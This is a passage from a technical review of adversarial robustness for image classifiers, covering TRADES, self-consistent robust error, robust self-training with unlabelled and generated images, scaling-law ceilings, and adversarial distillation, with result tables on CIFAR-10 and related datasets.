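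|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 425.7 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 80.7 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| PGD training | 26.2 | 83.5 | 43.5 | 16.3 | 49.9 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 28.0 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 14.8 | 44.6 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 22.4 | 85.6 | 46.6 | 14.2 | 47.7 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 13.1 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 14.5 | 42.7 |

Smoother networks were generally more robust, and TRADES with a weight of 6 produced the smoothest and most robust one. But smoothness alone does not determine robustness. The gradient penalty produced a network almost as smooth as the one trained using TRADES with a weight of 1, but only half as robust.

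The relationship between smoothness and robustness was also loose on Restricted ImageNet, where smoothing beyond a certain point lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Raising the TRADES weight from 3 to 6 halved the Lipschitz constant, from 397 to 201, but robust accuracy hardly changed, at 82.3% and 82.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 88.9%. At a weight of 1, the constant was 2,145, yet robust accuracy was still 79.9% and clean accuracy was 92.3%. Natural training gave 7.9% robust accuracy and 93.5% clean accuracy.

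The CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES at a weight of 6 correctly classified 98.9% of its training images when they were clean and 91.2% when they were attacked. On new images, its accuracy under attack was below 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off results from current training methods and not from the task.

They then tried dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalisation. It narrowed every robust gap that they report for the robust methods, but partly by making the networks worse on their training images. Adding each gap to the test accuracy gives the robust accuracy on training images:

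| Dataset and training | Train, no dropout | Test, no dropout | Train, dropout | Test, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, TRADES weight 3 | 87.7 | 54.4 | 70.3 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES weight 6 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 78.8 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 93.5 | 43.5 | 87.1 | 43.1 |

On SVHN, dropout shrank the gap for TRADES by 25 points, but only 8 of those came from improvement on test images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 91.9% to 94.1%, so robustness and accuracy did not conflict there. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES less, and it made the network trained with PGD rougher, raising its Lipschitz constant from 26.2 to 31.6. This result contradicts a statement in the paper that dropout makes networks smoother with all methods. Each figure comes from a single training run.

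Large gaps could arise because training methods generalise badly or because there is too little data for any method to generalise well, and these experiments cannot distinguish between the two. Dropout shows that better training can recover some of the loss, but a shortage of data could still explain much of the gap that remains on CIFAR-10.

The choice of training images may also affect the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the signal in a hard example is smaller than the attack radius, so an attacker can reverse it. In this model, adding hard examples to the training set raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them, because the network learns to use this real but reversible signal.

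### Is a constant output the right goal?

The smoothness penalty, in all its versions, counts any change in the output within the ball as a fault. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this is a mistake, because the true class probabilities also change from one image to the next. Let $q(y|x)$ be these true probabilities. Averaged over labels, PGD training in effect minimises

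$$\max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|x')\big]$$

Suppose the true probability that a blurred digit is a 4 is 0.9, and that it falls to 0.8 at the edge of the ball. A network that gives exactly these probabilities still has a loss of about 0.037. It could lower its loss by changing more slowly than the truth. Pang and colleagues propose comparing the network with the truth at the same point, which they call the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

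$$\max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(y|x')\,\|\,p(y|x')\big]$$

This is zero for a network that gives the true probabilities, so robustness and accuracy no longer pull in different directions.

Nobody knows the true probabilities around a photograph, so SCORE cannot be minimised directly. If a true distance replaces the KL divergence, however, the triangle inequality ties the two objectives together. Let $M$ be the usual robust error, $S$ the self-consistent one, and $C$ the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. Then

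$$|M - C| \;\le\; S \;\le\; M + C$$

Lowering $M$ lowers the upper limit on $S$, so ordinary adversarial training helps at first. Once $M$ falls below $C$, the lower limit on $S$ starts to rise, because the network is now smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional example, $C$ was about 0.12, and $S$ began to increase when $M$ reached about that value. Pang and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why robust networks overfit when trained too long.

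Training with plain distances worked poorly, so the group used the squared error between the two sets of probabilities. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The group clipped large loss values in the squared-error runs.

| Training | KL: clean | KL: AutoAttack | Squared error: clean | Squared error: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.5 | 48.4 | 82.8 | 49.6 |
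| TRADES, weight 6 | 81.5 | 49.1 | 83.8 | 49.6 |

Both methods raised both accuracies without extra computation. The gains are modest and only weakly support the theory behind the methods. The squared-error version still compares the output at the perturbed image with the target for the clean one, so it too rewards a constant output. It may work better simply because squared error is bounded, whereas the KL divergence grows without limit when the network gives a likely class almost no probability.

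Pang and colleagues criticize the training objective, not the goal of keeping the answer correct throughout the ball. They accept that the correct class stays the same there, and they evaluate their networks' robust accuracy in the usual way. They acknowledge that a trade-off can remain under their definition when training data are limited, and they expect it to disappear only with more data.

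## How extra images change the trade-off

If a shortage of training images limits robust accuracy, more images should help, and they may not need labels. The smoothness penalty works on any image, labelled or not, so Miyato and colleagues could use unlabelled images to make up for missing labels. In 2019 several groups used unlabelled images to improve robustness. The 50,000 labelled images of CIFAR-10 are enough to reach a clean accuracy of about 96%, but too few for stability around the training images to carry over to new ones. An ordinary classifier can therefore label extra images fairly reliably, and a second network can learn stability from them.

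### Which examples need labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, first worked this out in a simple model with two classes, −1 and +1. In one version, every input equals the label plus a lot of Gaussian noise. The learner multiplies each labelled input by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

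Suppose each example has 100,000 inputs, each with a noise variance of 1,000, and an attacker can move each input by 0.2. A classifier built from ten labelled examples has about 84% clean accuracy but about 27% robust accuracy. This classifier then labels 1,000 new examples, which are averaged in the same way to build a new classifier. About 16% of the new labels are wrong, which shrinks the signal in the average to 68% of its full size but leaves its direction unchanged. The noise shrinks much more because there are a hundred times as many examples, and the new classifier's robust error is below 0.01%.

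In general, if $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for a useful clean accuracy in this model, a useful robust accuracy takes about

$$n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs, apart from constants and a logarithm. Carmon and colleagues proved that $n_0$ labels still suffice if the remaining examples are unlabelled, though the constant is larger. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved a similar result for a less noisy version, in which a single label is enough.

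If only a fraction $a$ of the unlabelled examples contain any signal, the total number needed grows by a factor of $1/a^2$. For example, if half of them are irrelevant, four times as many are needed.

### Robust self-training

The method that Carmon and colleagues derived from this model has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label $\tilde y$ to every extra image $\tilde x$.
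3. Train a new network on both sets with a robust loss.

With $w$ as the weight of the extra images, the last step minimises

$$\sum_i L_{\text{rob}}(x_i, y_i) + w\sum_j L_{\text{rob}}(\tilde x_j, \tilde y_j)$$

where $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the KL version of the TRADES loss with a smoothness weight of 6.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web search results from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most of the collection falls outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the group trained a classifier to recognise those classes and an eleventh for everything else. After removing near-copies of the test images, they took the 50,000 images that the classifier most confidently assigned to each of the ten classes. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed something else.

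The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. The attack was PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, released WRN-34-10 | none | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| TRADES, retrained WRN-28-10 | none | 84.5 | 54.1 |
| Robust self-training, WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 89.7 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary self-training, WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0 |

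On the same network, the extra images added 8.4 points of robust accuracy and 5.2 points of clean accuracy. They did not improve robustness without the robust loss. They also prevented a form of overfitting that had lowered robust test accuracy late in training and forced the group to stop the TRADES run early.

An experiment on SVHN measured how much the missing labels matter. The dataset has 531,000 extra training digits with known labels, so the researchers could compare training on true labels with training on pseudo-labels. At a radius of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra digits, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels, so nearly all of the gain came from the images themselves.

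On CIFAR-10, 8,000 labels plus the unlabelled images gave about the same robust accuracy as TRADES with all 50,000 labels. This comparison slightly overstates how well the method works with few labels, because the classifier that selected the extra images had trained on every label. Adding more images also had diminishing returns, with 100,000 extra images giving about half the gain of 500,000.

Stronger augmentation had greatly improved ordinary semi-supervised learning, but it did not make up for the lack of extra images here. Without extra images or early stopping, Cutout raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 51.2%, still below the released TRADES network. AutoAugment, a set of learned augmentations, did not raise it.

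The extra images also improved robustness that is guaranteed against every attack within a given radius. In randomised smoothing, the classifier's answer is the class it chooses most often on noisy copies of the image, and a theorem gives a radius within which that answer can't change. Carmon and colleagues trained for this with a KL penalty under random noise instead of the worst perturbation. Certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. Random noise gave TRADES's competitors almost no robustness at 8/255, so the result here depends on both the vote over noisy copies and the much smaller radius.

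### Fixed labels or the network's own predictions

The extra images can also be used without pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues compared two variants of what they call unsupervised adversarial training. The online-target variant uses the penalty of virtual adversarial training, again with the clean output held constant, but over an ℓ∞ ball and with a ten-step search. The fixed-target variant applies PGD training to pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier. The full method, UAT++, sums the two losses.

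For the online target, the group searches for the perturbation that most lowers the score of the predicted class relative to the others. This needs no label, and it determines the perturbation's sign, which power iteration leaves arbitrary. The search avoids the KL divergence, whose gradient is zero at the clean image, because a random starting point that happens to make the network more confident would send the search in the wrong direction.

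For CIFAR-10 they kept 4,000 labels and treated 32,000 other training images as unlabelled. For SVHN they kept 1,000 labels and 60,000 unlabelled images, with a radius of 0.01. Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5 | 66.0 |
| With unlabelled images (UAT++) | 54.1 | 84.4 |
| Same images, all labelled | 55.5 | 86.2 |

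In two results, UAT++ captures about 94% and 91% of the improvement that full labelling would bring. Uesato and colleagues state that it captures more than 95%, but their figures of 97.6% and 97.9% are ratios of the accuracies.

Virtual adversarial training was adapted to the same task by replacing its power iteration with a single gradient-sign step of length ε. The online-target variant beat this version by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on SVHN. The main difference was the online-target variant's longer search, so a search good enough for clean accuracy can be too weak for robustness.

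Fixed targets did clearly better than online ones on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues found the same with their adaptation of virtual adversarial training, which minimised the penalty on the 500,000 extra images without using pseudo-labels. Their adaptation reached 56.5% robust and 83.2% clean accuracy, compared with 62.5% and 89.7% for robust self-training on the same network. They suggest that a robustly trained network never becomes accurate enough on clean images to learn from its own predictions, whereas the ordinary classifier is accurate from the start.

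Entropy minimisation, which had helped virtual adversarial training when there were few labels, made results worse here. On a smaller network, raising its weight from 0 to 0.6 lowered clean accuracy from 81.5% to 60.0% and robust accuracy from 53.6% to 43.4%.

The online target can also collapse. When Uesato and colleagues let the gradient flow through the clean output as well, and used no fixed labels, the network learned to give all classes equal probability on the unlabelled images, and its test accuracy was close to chance. Carmon and colleagues' adaptation allowed the same gradient but did not collapse, perhaps because it used all 50,000 labels.

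Wrong pseudo-labels do surprisingly little damage to robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues weakened the classifier that supplied the labels, and robust accuracy hardly changed as the classifier's error rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48% error, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with labelled images alone. Under ordinary training, clean accuracy fell far more, by about 0.8 points for every point of error in the pseudo-labels. A wrong label still trains the network to give the same answer throughout the ball around an image, which is the most important thing for it to learn.

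### How much survives a stronger attack

The gains from 2019 look smaller under better attacks. Uesato and colleagues also tested their networks with MultiTargeted, which runs a separate PGD search with 20 restarts towards each wrong class. The extra images come from 80 Million Tiny Images. The number after "WRN" is the network's depth.

| Network | Extra images | Clean | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
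|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, WRN-34 | none | 84.92 | 57.11 | 52.58 |
| UAT++, WRN-34 | 200,000 | 85.85 | 62.18 | 53.35 |
| UAT++, WRN-34 | 500,000 | 78.34 | 58.04 | 48.99 |
| UAT++, WRN-70 | 200,000 | 86.75 | 62.89 | 55.04 |
| UAT++, WRN-106 | 200,000 | 86.46 | 63.65 | 56.30 |

At a depth of 34, the extra images added five points under the weaker attack but less than one under the stronger. Tripling the depth then added three more points. The smaller network could not fit the enlarged training set robustly, so much of the benefit appeared only in the deeper network. The set of 500,000 images made results worse, which the group attributes to irrelevant pictures. Carmon's group had succeeded with the same number of images from the same collection, but had chosen them with a classifier trained to reject images outside the ten classes.

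### How correct examples can raise the error

Extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy, which is hard to explain if robustness inevitably lowers clean accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) offer limited training data as an explanation. They assume that a perturbed image keeps its true label, so adversarial training adds only correctly labelled examples, but such examples can still make a model worse.

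Their analysis concerns linear regression, in which the true answer is a weighted sum of the inputs with no noise. There are more weights than examples, so many choices of weights fit the data exactly, and the learner picks the weights whose squares have the smallest sum.

Let the true weights be (1, 0, 1). The inputs vary independently around zero, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 10. The learner sees one example, (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 1, and picks the weights (0, 0, 1). Only the first weight is wrong, and the average squared error is 1. Now add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1. It fixes the sum of the first two weights at 1, and the preference for small weights splits that sum evenly, giving (½, ½, 1). The first weight has improved but the second has got worse, and the second matters ten times as much. The error rises to

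$$1\times\tfrac14 + 10\times\tfrac14 = 2.75$$

Extra correct examples can raise the error because the learner treats all weights alike when it chooses among solutions, although some weights affect the error more than others. They could never raise it if all inputs had the same variance and were uncorrelated, or if the examples together determined every weight. More data can therefore remove the problem, and on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks as the labelled training set grows.

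Robust self-training corrects the mismatch by using unlabelled data to learn how much each direction matters. Of all the weights that fit both examples, it chooses the ones whose answers on unlabelled data differ least from those of the original solution, (0, 0, 1). The result is about (0.91, 0.09, 1), with an error of 0.09.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that self-training always works in their setting, given unlimited unlabelled data. Their version requires the weights to fit every labelled example and to give the same answer on all perturbed copies of any input, labelled or not. The weights that do so form a flat set, like a line or a plane, which contains the true weights. Self-training moves the original solution to the nearest point of that set, where distance means disagreement on unlabelled data. By Pythagoras's theorem, this move can't take the solution further from any point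 in the set, including the true weights. The distance to the true weights determines the clean error, so the clean error cannot rise. Since perturbations no longer change any answer, the robust error equals the clean error.

The result holds only partly for networks on CIFAR-10. Self-training with the same 500,000 extra images raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, so self-training removed somewhat more than half of the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training at a radius of 8/255. At a smaller radius, adversarial training with self-training had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training for every number of labels tested. For small rotations and shifts, adversarial training had not lowered clean accuracy even without self-training, and self-training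 raised it by nearly another point.

The remaining gap could exist because networks are nonlinear, because 500,000 images is still a limited sample, or because some perturbations at 8/255 may change what a picture shows.

### Images from generative models

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with images from generative models, which learn to produce new pictures resembling their training set. These models had trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An ordinary classifier labelled the generated images, and the robust network then trained with TRADES on a mixture of real and generated images.

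Even poor-quality images helped a little. The group fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and drew a million extremely blurry images from these distributions. When these images made up a fifth of each batch, robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points, about as much as the group had gained in earlier tests by switching from PGD training to TRADES.

Realistic images helped more, but the standard measure of realism did not predict how much. With a WRN-28-10, a million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, added 6.29 points. Images from StyleGAN2 scored slightly better on that measure but added 3.73. Gowal and colleagues suspected that StyleGAN2 had partly memorised its training set, because its images lay slightly closer to training images than to test images, and extra images need to resemble the real ones without repeating them. An earlier paper,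 *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), had reported the same gain from diffusion images and much smaller gains from two other kinds of generator.

The group trained several networks with and without generated images, so their results separate the effect of these images from the effect of network size. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the stronger of two attack suites, AutoAttack and a combination that includes MultiTargeted.

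| Network | No generated images | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64 | – | 58.50 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 63.58 | 66.10 |

The 100 million extra images added 7.9 to 9.0 points, and moving from the smallest network to the largest added 6.5 to 7.6. The two gains are nearly independent. The runs with 100 million images also lasted five times as long as those with one million, so some of the gain in the last column comes from longer training. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.3% to 88.7% for the largest network.

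The gains varied between datasets. At 8/255, a million generated images added about 4 points of robust accuracy on SVHN and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. On full ImageNet, at 4/255, training on five million images added less than one point.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, improving on the previous best results without outside data by 4.6 and 8.0 points. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which reused their images for certified defences, reports that they kept only the fifth of the images that a classifier was most confident about for their smallest set. In both papers, 70% of the images in each epoch were generated and 30% were real.

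The loss contributed much less to this progress. The later networks still used TRADES, with a smoothness weight close to the original value of 6. Raghunathan's group found that replacing PGD training with TRADES, using the same extra images, raised robust accuracy from 58.5% to 63.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.8% to 89.7%. The loss mostly sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy, while extra images and larger networks improve both.

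### Scaling and its predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this recipe could go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million generated images of seven levels of quality. They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

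$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same. $B$ and $E$ are smaller when the generated images are more realistic.

According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. By this standard, the network from Wang's group was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its robust accuracy was a record in 2024, about three points above the previous best on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust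 classifiers.

The 2019 TRADES network had 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy has since risen by almost nine points and robust accuracy by more than twenty, with essentially the same objective. The boundary error fell from about 32% to 20%.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Training the best networks of the time took a little over $10^{21}$ operations. These predictions are long extrapolations from one family of networks and one training method, and a more efficient method would change the estimate of the computation needed.

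To find out where the ceiling comes from, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They got about 64% right, and did about 25 points better on the same images before the attack. If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the original label no longer fits. In 39% of these, the perturbation had made the image look so much like something else that most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

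Those images are evidence against the assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 never changes the true class, and much of the argument about the trade-off depends on that assumption. Yang and colleagues had found that real images of different classes are several times further apart than 8/255, but they measured only distances between images in the datasets. An attacked image that changes class does not have to be near any dataset image of its new class. The human figures are rough, because there were only three participants, all from the research team, and the pictures were 32 pixels wide. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people, so 90.5% does not measure human robustness.

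### Learning from a robust teacher

Large robust networks take a lot of compute to run, so it is useful to train smaller ones to imitate them. In adversarial distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities even when an attacker has perturbed the student's input. In robust self-training, the teacher is an ordinary classifier and supplies only labels. A more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student, and sometimes it produces a worse one.

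*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* traces these failures to training images that the student cannot learn robustly. For each of four network designs, the researchers trained 60 networks with six methods and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong, testing each network at its most robust point in training. The count was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. Larger networks can learn most of these images, so the labels are not simply wrong.

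Suppose that, in a two-class problem, an image's class depends on a feature the student cannot represent, so the student gives each class a probability of ½. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is the difference between the student's probability and the teacher's. If the teacher also gives each class ½, the gradient is zero and the image does not change the student. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.99, the gradient has a size of 0.49 until the student's prediction moves towards the teacher's, which can happen only if the student memorises the noise in that image. In a simplified two-layer network, the researchers prove that this memorised noise eventually overpowers the robust feature that the student had learned from other images.

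The best teacher for a small network is one that is uncertain about the images the student cannot learn. This uncertainty predicted the student's robustness well, whereas the teacher's own robustness did not. The choice of teacher also mattered when the teacher was a version of the same network. Students overfitted less when taught by an early version that generalised well, and more when taught by the final, overfitted version.

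A frozen teacher can also replace labels altogether. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The encoder turns a picture into a list of features and has no classes. If $f_0$ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $f$ the copy in training, they minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

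averaged over unlabelled images. This is the fixed-target idea applied to features. If the target were the copy's own output, the copy could reduce the loss to zero by giving every picture the same features, but the frozen original rules that out. It also keeps the features of clean pictures close to their old values, so a system built on the original encoder can use the robust one without retraining.
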